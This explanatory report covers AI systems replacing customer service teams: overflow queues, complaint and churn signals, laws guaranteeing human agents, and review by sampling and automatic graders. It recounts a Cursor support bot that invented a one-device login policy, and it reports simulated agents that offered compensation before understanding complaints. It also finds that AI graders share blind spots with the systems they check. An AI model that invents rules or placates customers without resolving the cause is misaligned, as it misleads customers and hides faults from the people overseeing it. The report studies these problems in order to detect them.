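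Mixed roles seem better for a small team because the agents keep seeing ordinary cases, which is how they learn that a courier marks parcels as delivered too early or that a rule keeps causing arguments. If the AI often hands over angry customers, agents can take turns handling them for short periods, and the company can base pay on the quality of the outcome as well as the number of cases.

### When one fault reaches everyone at once

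Average workload is a poor guide to how many human agents a company should keep. Suppose the service with 10,000 contacts a day is open for ten hours, so it gets an average of 1,000 an hour. The AI system hands over 5% of them to ten remaining agents, who can each finish six cases an hour. Alibaba's figures imply about 24 short chats an hour per agent, but phone calls and difficult cases take longer. On average, the team receives 50 cases an hour and can finish 60, so it appears to have enough agents.

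One morning the refund tool breaks, and for three hours the AI system hands over an extra 200 customers an hour. The team falls behind by 190 cases an hour, so 570 people are waiting by the time the tool works again. The last of them will wait nine and a half hours. The team can then finish only ten more cases an hour than it receives, so it needs 57 hours, or almost six working days, to clear the queue.

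The old team of 200 was just as busy on average, but it received 1,000 contacts an hour and could finish 1,200, so it could have taken another 200 without a queue forming. Replacing the team cut that spare capacity to ten cases an hour, but a fault in the AI system can still affect as many customers as before. The Commonwealth Bank needed reserves even before it had carried out its cuts, and told team leaders to answer the phones when calls rose.

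An AI system that hands over fewer cases when waits are long will keep more of them just when its tools are failing. Customers in the queue will also get in touch again, and the software should recognise them so that they don't take up two places.

The simplest protection is to notice when cases share a cause. Software can count handovers by topic and alert a person when one topic reaches, say, three times its usual hourly number. If the only problem is a broken tool, the AI system can tell customers that their refunds are delayed and that the company will complete them without further contact. Staff can then fix the tool and work through a list of payments instead of handling 570 separate cases.

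If each case needs individual judgement, the team would need about eight extra agents to clear the 570 cases in one ten-hour day while keeping up with normal handovers. These could be employees who have moved to other departments, as long as they still have access to the software and have used it recently. The company could check this with a drill, sending the team 200 test cases in an hour and timing how long it takes to recognise the common cause and call in the extra agents.

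### Keeping up skills

People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, but it is less clear that AI assistance has this effect on human agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at periods when agents' AI assistant broke down. Agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, and the gain was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions most closely, so they seem to have learned from it.

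The breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy. The researchers could measure only how long the chats took, and a faster answer can be wrong. More importantly, these agents still handled every conversation and saw how customers reacted to the suggestions. After a replacement, the remaining agents no longer see most ordinary questions, so the result is little reassurance about them.

The company can keep its agents in practice by sending them a random 2% of ordinary contacts from the start, without AI suggestions. In the example, that is 200 contacts a day, which would require about four more agents to keep the team's workload the same. Reviewers can compare the agents' answers with the terms of sale, and a rising error rate would show that skills are slipping. A random sample works better than letting agents choose, because they would probably avoid the topics they have forgotten.

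The practice contacts also give the team spare capacity. When the refund tool breaks, the AI system can take back the practice contacts that don't involve refunds, so all 14 agents can work on the handovers. They finish 84 cases an hour, and about 500 people are waiting when the tool is repaired. If the agents wait a little longer before resuming the practice contacts, they can clear the queue in about 15 hours instead of 57.

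## Noticing complaints, and customers who give up without complaining

After an AI system replaces a customer service team, the remaining human agents can correct only the cases that reach them. If the system wrongly refuses a customer's request and she accepts the refusal, her case never reaches those agents, and whether the company hears about it depends on what she does next.

### Complaining and leaving

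In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers respond when a company's quality falls. They can complain (voice) or take their business elsewhere (exit). A complaint usually comes with a reason, but when a customer leaves, the company sees only slightly lower sales and has to guess why. Hirschman also argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so a company with good competitors can lose the people most likely to tell it what is wrong.

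Either way, the customer has to notice the problem first. At the online shop whose guidance counted 30 days from the order date, a customer who believes the refusal was correct sees no reason to complain and may well keep shopping there. This is a silent failure, meaning a contact that went wrong without producing a complaint, a handover or an alarm.

The number of complaints is the number of errors multiplied by the share of affected customers who complain. If a shop makes 100 errors a week and 20% of those customers complain, it gets 20 complaints. If it makes 200 errors and 10% complain, it also gets 20. Complaints can even fall while errors rise. If complaints drop from 20 to 14 while the share who complain halves from 20% to 10%, errors have risen from 100 to 140.

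Replacing a team with AI probably changes both how many customers complain and how many give up without complaining. In the call centre, the customer was already talking to someone who could pass on her objection. Now she may have to find a complaint form, although some people will find it easier to contradict a machine than a person.

The share of wrongly refused customers who complain also affects how long a repeated error lasts. If each has a 20% chance of complaining, the shop has a 95% chance of receiving at least one complaint after 14 wrong refusals. Reaching the same 95% takes 29 refusals if the chance of complaining is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%.

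A company can measure how much the ease of complaining matters by showing a random half of its customers a button marked "this answer is wrong". Both halves use the same AI system, so they get about the same number of wrong answers. If reviewers uphold 60 complaints from the half with the button and 20 from the other half, at least two-thirds of the customers without the button who noticed an error did not complain.

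Comparing the AI system with human agents requires the same care. If the company sends a random 2% of ordinary contacts to its human agents for practice, it can send every customer the same short complaint form the next day, whether the AI system or a human agent answered them. If the human agents handle 200 practice contacts a day and 1% of those lead to upheld complaints, there will be about 60 upheld complaints against them in a month. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as one group having twice the complaint rate of the other.

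### A telecom company's voice AI

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecommunications company that replaced its phone menu with an AI system that callers could talk to. At first, callers spent longer with the AI and asked for a human agent more often. Both effects were temporary, but complaints fell and stayed lower.

The AI system may have solved more problems than the menu had. But callers may also have found it harder to complain, or stopped expecting complaints to help.

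Some of the results favour the first explanation. When the AI system failed to recognise what callers said, they asked for human agents more often and complained more, so the system had not simply cut off complaints. Complaints also did not rise again when demand for human agents subsided, as they should have if they had fallen only because more callers were reaching human agents.

The AI system reduced complaints about simple requests from both experienced and inexperienced customers, but complaints about complex requests fell as customers gained experience with the system. These customers may have learned how to phrase difficult requests, or they may have given up without complaining.

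Callers also know at once when a machine has misheard them, but not when it misstates a refund rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that customers will complain about failures they notice, but almost no evidence about failures they don't. It also provides little evidence about replacing people, because the AI system replaced a phone menu. The larger reductions among older customers may only mean that the menu had worked badly for them.

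### What each signal misses

Companies have other signs of trouble, including chargebacks, which are card payments that a bank reverses after the customer disputes them. Each sign can miss a serious error or raise a false alarm, so companies need to check it against other evidence.

| Signal | How it misleads | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Self-service rate | It counts customers who gave up as successes | Repeat contacts, and whether the customer got what she asked for |
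| Ratings | Correct refusals get low scores, and friendly wrong answers can get high ones | Complaints that a reviewer has upheld |
| Repeat contacts | They leave out customers who believe a wrong answer, give up or come back late | Follow-up calls to customers who did not return |
| Requests for a person | Many customers want a person however good the answers are | How often the human agent changes the answer |
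| Abandoned chats | Customers who have their answer also close the window | Refunds, bookings and other actions in the company's records |
| Cancellations | They come late and have many causes | Recent contacts of the customers who left |
| Chargebacks | They cover only card payments, arrive weeks later and include some dishonest claims | The company's earlier refusals to the same customers |
| Complaints to a regulator | They are few and slow, and come from unusually persistent people | Complaints to the company on the same topic |
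| Public posts | They over-represent well-connected customers, and some are untrue | The AI system's answer to the same question |

The self-service rate also doesn't show which customers give up. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that customers with time to spare will keep trying, while someone who has to fit a refund dispute into a lunch break gives up. The customers who complain may therefore be the ones with the most free time, and a company that fixes only what they complain about will neglect the others.

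Ratings can also fall without a clear rise in repeat contacts, as happened with the AI system's chats at Alibaba.

A seven-day window for repeat contacts is too short for some problems. If the AI system tells a customer that her refund is on its way when it isn't, she may not find out until her next card statement. The window should depend on the topic, perhaps a day for a password reset and six weeks for a refund.

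An increase in requests for a person is hard to interpret just after a launch, because in the telecom experiment such requests rose while complaints fell. Many customers also want a person to be available on principle. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI for customer service offer a way to reach a human agent. Half also said generative AI made their interactions easier. People can value an option they rarely use, so the 87% does not predict how many will ask for a person. But customers unwilling to use AI for service most often said that being able to switch to a human agent might change their minds.

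A newer problem is that companies can't see the errors customers get from outside tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. In the same survey, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool as the company's own chatbot in their most recent service interaction. If ChatGPT misstates a shop's returns policy, the shop has no record of the conversation. But outside tools can also help catch errors, since a customer can paste in the shop's refusal and its terms of sale and ask whether the two are consistent.

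Cancellations are a poor way to detect errors because far more customers leave for other reasons. Suppose a subscription service has 10,000 customers and normally loses 2% of them, or 200, each month. If 200 customers get a wrong answer and this doubles their chance of leaving, the service loses about four more. The monthly total typically varies by about 14 by chance. Even if the company looked only at those 200 customers, it would see about eight cancellations instead of four, and eight or more would cancel about one month in 20 even without the error. Cancellations are more useful for estimating the damage after the company has found an error some other way.

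### Combining the signals

Most of these signals would barely change in the first week of the shop's wrong refund rule. The self-service rate might even improve, since refusing a refund takes less work than paying one. The refusals would probably be the earliest sign.

Suppose the shop normally gets 200 refund requests a week and refuses ten of them. After the bad edit, it also refuses 20 customers who are in the last week of the promised period, which makes 30 refusals. An alarm set at 18 refusals would go off by chance in only about one normal week in a hundred, but it would almost certainly go off in the first week after the edit, even if every customer believed the refusal.

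Refusal counts miss some errors too. If the rule was wrong from the day the AI system launched, the system has no earlier figure for comparison, though the human team's old records can supply one. Some wrong answers also don't show up in the transactions, such as telling a customer that a pan is safe in the dishwasher when it isn't. A customer who knows better can object, so the shop should also have the button for reporting a wrong answer.

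That still leaves customers who believe a wrong answer that has no effect on the records. The shop can call a random sample of people whose contacts ended without a human agent, ask what the AI system told them, and compare this with the true policy. Asking whether they were satisfied would not work, because someone who believes a wrong answer may be satisfied. If the AI system misinformed 3% of these customers, 100 completed calls would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one.

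Counting repeat contacts, adjusted for topic, also picks up customers who know something is wrong but don't file a complaint. Chargebacks, complaints to regulators and public posts arrive later, but they reveal problems even when the company's own complaint form is broken.

Someone should read all of these signals together, sorted by topic. In many companies, chargebacks go to finance, letters from regulators to the lawyers, and public posts to marketing. Two chargebacks, a post and five repeat contacts would not worry any of them. But if all eight are about late returns, that is a good reason to reread the returns policy.

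### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, customers caught a customer support error at Anysphere, which makes Cursor, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. Cursor had begun logging users out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that when customers asked support about it, an email signed "Sam" called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to a New York Times report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, the supposed policy no longer let customers use Cursor on more than one computer.

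No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI system. A user posted on the forums Hacker News and Reddit about the logouts and the reply. The story spread among programmers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a founder of Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit that the reply was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

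The users had found a real fault and reported it to the right department. The AI system treated their reports as questions and answered them with an invented one-device rule, so anyone who believed the answer had no reason to report the fault again. A human agent who had never heard of such a rule would probably have asked a colleague about it, especially after the second or third customer.

Cursor was lucky that its customers were programmers, who compare experiences on public forums. A restriction to one computer is also unusual enough to provoke an argument. Customers of an online shop rarely discuss their refunds with one another, so the same kind of error could last much longer there. By the time an error becomes a popular topic on Hacker News, it has already done some damage to the company's reputation.

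Another Cursor customer, Melanie Warrick, quietly stopped using the tool. She told Goldman that it kept showing her an error message and that support sent the same canned answer several times, which she thought was probably AI-generated. If she had not spoken to a journalist, Anysphere would have had little to learn from except her repeated contacts with support.

Truell later wrote on Hacker News that Cursor had fixed the login fault and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The label gives customers a reason to doubt an odd answer, which makes them more likely to object. But it doesn't stop the AI system from inventing another policy, and customers still have to find the mistake.

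### When the AI system handles the complaint

A complaint helps the company only if whoever receives it finds out what went wrong. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* tested this with 2,500 simulated complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services, based on real exchanges between customers and brands on the social network X. One language model played the customer, who revealed the details gradually, and seven others each played the company's agent. GPT-5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how well it handled the process, and how appropriate the remedy was.

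Every model scored best on the remedy. GPT-5's remedy scores were 19% higher than its treatment scores and 13% higher than its process scores. For the weaker GPT-4o mini, the gaps were 28% and 31%.

The models often offered money before they understood the problem. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, made a goodwill offer in its first reply, when the customer had revealed only about 19% of the relevant details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best performers, made its first offer within two replies in 79% of conversations. These models offered more for more serious complaints, so they could judge how bad a failure was, but they didn't ask enough questions.

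An early payment, like the online shop's goodwill refund, can satisfy the customer without correcting the underlying mistake. An AI system that pays quickly could do this hundreds of times, and the shop's records would show each complaint as resolved.

When GPT-4o mini acted as the shop's agent, 48% of the simulated customers gave up without a solution, compared with 3% for GPT-5. The models also failed to take the initiative with passive customers and gave in too easily to very aggressive ones. A company whose AI system behaves this way will overpay aggressive customers while hearing least from passive ones.

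Written procedures for handling complaints helped all four models tested with them. GPT-5's average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92, and Qwen3-32B's from 2.98 to 3.40. Adding examples of past cases to the procedures removed most of the gain, perhaps because the models had difficulty reconciling the examples with the general instructions. Telling the model to criticise and revise its own reply lowered the scores, often because the revision made a reasonable answer worse.

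Further training reduced the overpaying. A small Qwen model's average goodwill offer fell from about $86 to $45 after training on good examples and on pairs of better and worse replies, while its score rose from 2.95 to 3.58. So the models can handle complaints better without spending more.

The researchers did not test human agents, who may also pay to end an argument. The simulated agents had no policy manual and couldn't look anything up in the company's systems, so they had fewer ways to investigate than a real service would. Most of the models are also well behind current ones. But a company can easily check its own AI system for the same habit by comparing how much information it had about each case when it offered compensation. The company can also require the system to record a cause before it pays, and send a weekly count of payments by cause to the people responsible for the policies.

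### Laws that keep a person within reach

If the AI system misunderstands a complaint, the customer needs a way around the system, and lawmakers have begun to require one. California passed a law, AB 1609, in 2026, and New York City proposed a rule in October. The table draws on the text of the California law in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), and on accounts of the New York proposal by Brinsa and by Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.

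| | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Proposal, with a public hearing on 19 November 2026 |
| Who must comply | Businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Any company that does business in the city |
| Route to a person | A connection within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | A single step, such as pressing 0, to join a queue, or an alternative such as a callback |
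| Wrong answers | No rule | Repeatedly giving customers wrong or irrelevant answers becomes a deceptive practice |
| Required records | None | Yearly counts of contacts resolved without a transfer and of customers who came back within 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, plus repayment of customers' losses |

A business only has to make a "good faith effort" to meet California's time limits, and having commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance is enough. The limits apply only during regular business hours and don't cover emails, web forms or voicemail. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it.

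The law also excuses businesses during information technology outages, when an AI system may send the most customers to human agents. In the earlier example of a broken refund tool, ten agents fell so far behind that the last customer in the queue waited nine and a half hours. If the broken tool did not count as an outage, that team would miss the 15-minute limit, but it could still just about comply by giving everyone an appointment within one business day.

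California's law defines a customer service agent as a human being who provides direct service or support. It doesn't require the agent to be able to correct anything, so an agent bound by the same wrong rule as the AI system would satisfy it.

The original bill was stricter, with a limit of five minutes for both chat and phone, as announced by the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote it. According to GovTech, lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, objected to the early version, arguing that artificial time limits would rush agents, cause avoidable errors and stress, and put customers' data at risk. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute limit too rigid and argued that gaps in enforcement would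 undermine the bill's aims.

The worry about rushed agents is reasonable, since an agent needs time to read what the AI system has already told the customer. But the final law limits waiting times, not the length of conversations, and a busy team can gain time by offering appointments. The coalition also complained that the bill would force online platforms to offer phone support. The final version doesn't require a business to add a channel as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way.

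Unions as well as businesses had an interest in the bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored it, and the unions supporting it were worried about chatbots displacing workers.

New York's proposal deals more directly with wrong answers. It would penalise repeated ones and make companies count how many customers return within 72 hours, which is a check on the self-service rate. The count would miss customers who believed a wrong answer and those who discovered the mistake only after that, such as on next month's card statement. Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa's website, adds that the required logs would show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether the person fixed the problem.

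The city's case for the rule includes a 2023 Gartner survey, which Brinsa quotes. Customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Those chatbots were much weaker than today's AI systems, so the figures don't show current success rates, though disputes about money may still be among the hardest cases. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the rule was still only a proposal on 17 November, and advises companies to list their customer service chatbots now.

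The European Union has several narrower rules. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. Under Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, people who buy financial services online can ask for a human if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool, both before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The General Data Protection Regulation also provides for human intervention in some fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which may not include refusing a refund for a pair of shoes.

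PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human agent finishes. This makes handovers cheaper for the buyer, but Zendesk earns nothing from them. Buyers should therefore decide for themselves when the AI system hands over a case, and check that customers who ask for a person don't take longer to reach one after a software update.

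## Checking the AI system's conversations

Most signs of a wrong answer appear only after the customer acts, for example by complaining, coming back or cancelling. A company can also look for wrong answers by reading the conversations, as quality reviewers did for human agents.

### How much of the human team's work anyone checked

GAO's *Medicare* (2004) reports that the main contractor for Medicare's public helpline reviewed four calls a month for each human agent. Supervisors listened to each call, watched which scripts the agent opened and filled in a checklist covering courtesy and accuracy. In July 2004 they reviewed about 7,350 calls, and a subcontractor reviewed another 1,400. The line received between one and two million calls a month that summer, so reviewers heard fewer than one in 100.

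Call centres normally reviewed only a small number of each agent's calls. GAO cites a survey of 735 North American call centres in which the most common answers were four to five calls per agent each month and ten or more. Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* reports a 2013 poll with 115 responses, in which two-thirds of centres reviewed six or fewer.

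The reviews also overstated the helpline's accuracy. Their figure for July 2004 was 89%. That month, GAO's test callers, who knew the right answers, got accurate answers on 61% of their calls, or 68% of the calls that produced any answer. GAO asked only six questions, so the figures are not fully comparable. However, the reviewers' checklist had no specific criteria for accuracy, and reviewers could pass answers that were correct but incomplete.

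The contractor's reviewers scored agents and did not sort the results by question, so the contractor had no easy way to see when agents often got the same question wrong. Agents gave wrong answers to one of GAO's questions, about who qualified for a $600 credit towards prescription drugs, in 55 of 70 calls, mostly because they didn't open a second script that they needed. If only one in 200 of the 7,350 reviewed calls had been about this credit, the contractor would have had about 37 examples in a month, most of them answered wrongly. With an AI system, sorting by question is the obvious approach, because the same system answers everyone.

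### Recording everything

An AI system that answers by chat or email leaves a written record of every contact. The company should also store the documents the system retrieved, the result of each tool call and the version of the instructions it was given. Without these, a reviewer may see that an answer was wrong but not why.

To check phone calls, reviewers need the audio as well as the transcript. *Inquesto Score* (2026) tested 13 configurations of AI voice agents and found that 33% of failed calls failed only because of events in the audio, such as long silences before a reply. A reviewer with just the transcript would have passed them. Many of these failures annoy callers without misinforming them, but timing can also cause wrong answers. When one system waited for 0.4 seconds of silence before replying, instead of 1.1 seconds, it interrupted callers more and responded to requests they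 hadn't finished.

Someone still has to read the records. If a person needs five minutes to read a conversation and check the answer, 10,000 conversations a day would take 833 hours, or more than 100 full-time reviewers, about half of the 200-person team in the earlier examples. The company therefore has to have people read a sample, use software to read the conversations, or combine the two.

### How many conversations to read

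Suppose a share p of all conversations contains a certain error. The chance that none of n randomly chosen conversations contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For rare errors, the answer is close to 3/p. The table assumes a service with 10,000 conversations a day and reviewers who read 300 of them.

| Share with the error | Customers affected per day | Conversations to read | Days of review |
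|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | 100 |

Even if reviewers find no errors in 299 conversations, up to 100 customers a day could still be getting wrong answers.

Random samples are poor at finding errors confined to a small topic. Suppose the service has 100 topics, one of which is the warranty on refurbished phones. Ten customers a day ask about it, and the AI system gives all of them a wrong answer. A random sample of 300 conversations has only a 26% chance of including any of theirs. If reviewers instead read three conversations from each topic, they still read 300 and are certain to see the error three times.

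Sampling by topic also has weaknesses. If the warranty answer is wrong only for phones that were gifts, and a fifth of warranty conversations are about such phones, a sample of three has a 49% chance of including one. The sample also distorts the overall error rate unless the company weights each topic by its share of contacts. Three wrong answers in 300 conversations would give an error rate of 1%, although only 0.1% of customers got a wrong answer. The software that assigns topics will also misplace some conversations, especially those about new problems. Choosing some conversations by topic and others at random is therefore sensible.

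### Automatic graders

An automatic grader can read every conversation. The company gives it the transcript and a criterion, such as whether the AI system checked the delivery status before answering. The grader returns a pass or a fail, usually with a reason. The company can also give it company documents and the customer's records, and the errors it can find depend largely on what it receives.

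Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 conversations contain a serious error. The grader catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 conversations. Only 14% of its 575 flags are correct.

This is still much better than reading at random, since 575 random conversations would contain about six serious errors instead of 80. But the 9,425 conversations that the grader passed contain another 20, and nobody will read them unless the company plans for it.

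The number of flags is also a bad estimate of the number of errors, because the grader flags 5.75% of conversations when only 1% are wrong. If the company knows how often the grader errs, it can correct for this:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the figures above, the error rate is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%. Small mistakes in the false-flag rate change this estimate a lot. If the real false-flag rate is 4.5%, the error rate is 1.7%, and if it is 5.5%, the error rate is 0.3%. To measure the false-flag rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 7,300 correct conversations.

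The company also has to choose the grading criteria, and the human team's old scorecard may be a poor source. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses 30 questions from real contact centres' scorecards for human agents, and 20 of them are subjective. In NatWest's tests, described earlier, graders agreed with experts far less on empathy and frustration than on facts. A grader using such a scorecard would therefore mostly be answering the kind of question it judges least reliably.

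### Nubank's graders

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, built graders for an AI system that answers customers asking where their new card is. Three operations analysts labelled each example as a pass or a fail and explained why, and the majority decided the label. The grader was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

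The researchers first gave the grader a short handwritten prompt, then used a program called GEPA to improve it. GEPA used a stronger model to rewrite the prompt based on the grader's mistakes and the analysts' explanations, and kept the versions that worked best. The researchers tested the resulting prompt on examples that GEPA had not used.

| Criterion | Labelled examples | Always guessing the commoner label | Starter prompt | Optimised prompt |
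|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Card delivery data check | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The starter prompt was hardly better than guessing on the delivery data check, the closest of these to fact-checking, and it did worse on the verification of customer input. A company that writes a grader prompt in an afternoon and never compares its grades with people's labels could easily end up with a grader this poor. Gupta and colleagues think a few hundred good labels are enough.

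The grader's 89% accuracy comes from only 27 conversations, the 30% of examples for this criterion that the researchers held back for testing. The grader got 24 of them right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 98%. The study's very narrow margins of error only measure how much the results varied when the researchers repeated the run.

For three of the four criteria, the two labels were also about equally common in the examples. Errors in a live service may be much rarer. If a grader is right 82% of the time on both good and bad conversations, and 100 of 10,000 are bad, it flags 1,864 conversations, of which only about 4% are bad.

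Gupta and colleagues also checked whether seven OpenAI models gave the same verdicts on the card reissue criterion. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.11 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with the starter prompt, and reached 0.95 between GPT-5 and o3 with the optimised prompt. When passes and fails are equally common, a kappa of 0.95 means that two graders give the same verdict on about 97–98% of conversations.

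On the same criterion, the optimised grader, GPT-4.1-mini, matched the analysts 82% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 may well have matched them more often, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4.1-mini with the larger GPT-4.1. Their kappa of 0.75 means they agreed on about 87% of conversations, so GPT-4.1-mini still agreed somewhat more with GPT-4.1 than with the analysts.

The starter-prompt figures may be unreliable. In the agreement test, GPT-4.1-mini gave every conversation the same label, which would make it right about half the time, not 78%.

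The researchers reasonably take the high agreement as a sign that the new prompt made the criterion clear, but a clear criterion can be wrong. If a prompt wrongly stated that a refund period starts on the order date, all seven models would probably still agree with each other almost perfectly.

Imperfect graders can still help a company choose between versions of its AI system. Customers gave better ratings to the versions of Nubank's system in which graders found fewer failures. However, those customers could have believed a wrong answer.

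### When the reviewers know more than the grader

The technology company T-Tech compared an AI grader with human reviewers who had better information. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about a referral programme, which pays customers for recruiting friends. GPT-5.5 graded the answers using the documents and records that the system had retrieved. The human reviewers saw live customer records, as human agents do. At least three reviewers read each answer, and the researchers counted it as wrong if any of them flagged an error.

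On 1,025 answers, 83% of the grader's flags matched a human flag, and the grader caught 74% of the answers that people had flagged. The 83% is higher than the 14% in the earlier example mainly because flagged answers were so common. The figures imply that people flagged about 707 of the 1,025 answers and that the grader flagged about 107 of the other 318, or a third. At those rates, a service with 100 wrong answers among 10,000 would get about 3,400 flags, of which 2% would be on wrong answers. T-Tech had deliberately accepted extra flags to miss fewer errors.

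The researchers then examined all 291 disagreements.

| Reason for the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader missed a real error | 103 |
| People flagged currency symbols that their own review software had garbled | 70 |
| The grader flagged an unsupported but harmless addition | 67 |
| People missed an omission that the grader caught | 40 |
| Other | 11 |

Both the human reviewers and the grader made mistakes. The garbled symbols show why reviewers should see exactly what the customer saw. The 40 omissions suggest that a grader can be better than people at tedious work, such as checking whether an answer includes everything the rules require.

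Changing the grader changed the measured error rate more than most improvements to the AI system would. On a separate test, GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the final system's answers, while Kimi K3 flagged 1.5% of the same answers. Yet all four graders that Stoianov and colleagues tried found fewer errors in the final system than in an earlier version. A company can therefore use one grader to compare two versions, but it should not quote that grader's figure as the system's error rate.

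T-Tech relied on people to check the AI system's conversations. Its quality experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the live conversations they reviewed, and a critical error in 0.7% of a separate sample of 722. The system can look mediocre or very good, depending on which errors the company counts.

### Why graders miss the same errors

A grader that uses the online shop's faulty refund guidance will mark every wrong refusal as correct, as would a human reviewer with the same guidance. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, since checking an answer against the available sources cannot show that the sources are right. A more capable grader doesn't solve the problem, because it will still apply the wrong rule.

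Graders can also make the same factual errors as the AI system. If the company's documents don't cover whether a pan is dishwasher-safe, the system may answer from what it learned in training, and a grader trained on similar text may accept the answer even if it is wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this effect by having one model judge others, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong when they didn't know them. A company that upgrades its AI system but keeps an old, cheap grader may therefore see more correct answers flagged as errors.

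Newer graders are more accurate but still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were right 92% of the time on average. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders, and a majority vote raised accuracy only to 93%. Strong models from different developers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models, all from Google.

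Adding weaker models made the graders more independent of one another but did not always improve their verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the 11 were equivalent to about 3.8 independent graders. Their combined vote was right on 91.5% of these pairs, slightly less often than the three strong models. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed group was the most accurate, at 71%.

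In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A company that accepted every unanimous verdict would have accepted all 51 mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper kind of grader and found that language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even when they reasoned for longer. The human labels may be part of the cause, because people also disagreed on some of the items.

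Human errors seem to overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different developers, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting differs from checking refunds, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a human reviewer adds more new information than another model does.

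In the earlier example, the grader missed 20 of 100 serious errors. A second grader with the same 80% catch rate would catch 16 of those 20 if its misses were independent of the first grader's, but only about seven if the two graders' misses had a correlation of 0.56. It would also add more false flags.

### Checks that fail in different ways

A company should therefore combine checks that are unlikely to miss the same error.

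| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with independent records | Wrong documents, invented facts and broken promises | Errors in those records, and answers that no record can confirm |
| Test customers with known answers | Changes that break the answer to a familiar question | Questions that nobody thought to test |
| A grader from another developer | Leniency towards models from the same developer, and some slips | Wrong documents, and false beliefs that strong models share |
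| Human review of unflagged conversations | Errors that the graders regularly pass | Rare errors, and errors that reviewers can't see from their records |
| Alarms for sudden shifts by topic | New errors that change the usual numbers | Errors present since launch, slow changes and small topics |

Ordinary software, without a language model, could have caught the shop's wrong refund rule by checking each refusal against independent records. It would take the delivery date from the courier, count the days and compare the result with the terms of sale. The check would still make mistakes if the courier marked parcels as delivered a day early.

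The human team's old replies are another useful record. T-Tech had a language model split these replies into single factual claims and check each one against the company's documents and the customer's records. After editors revised the documents, these sources fully supported about 75% of 8,680 claims. About half of the unsupported claims concerned customer records that human agents could look up but that were missing or incomplete in the AI system's data.

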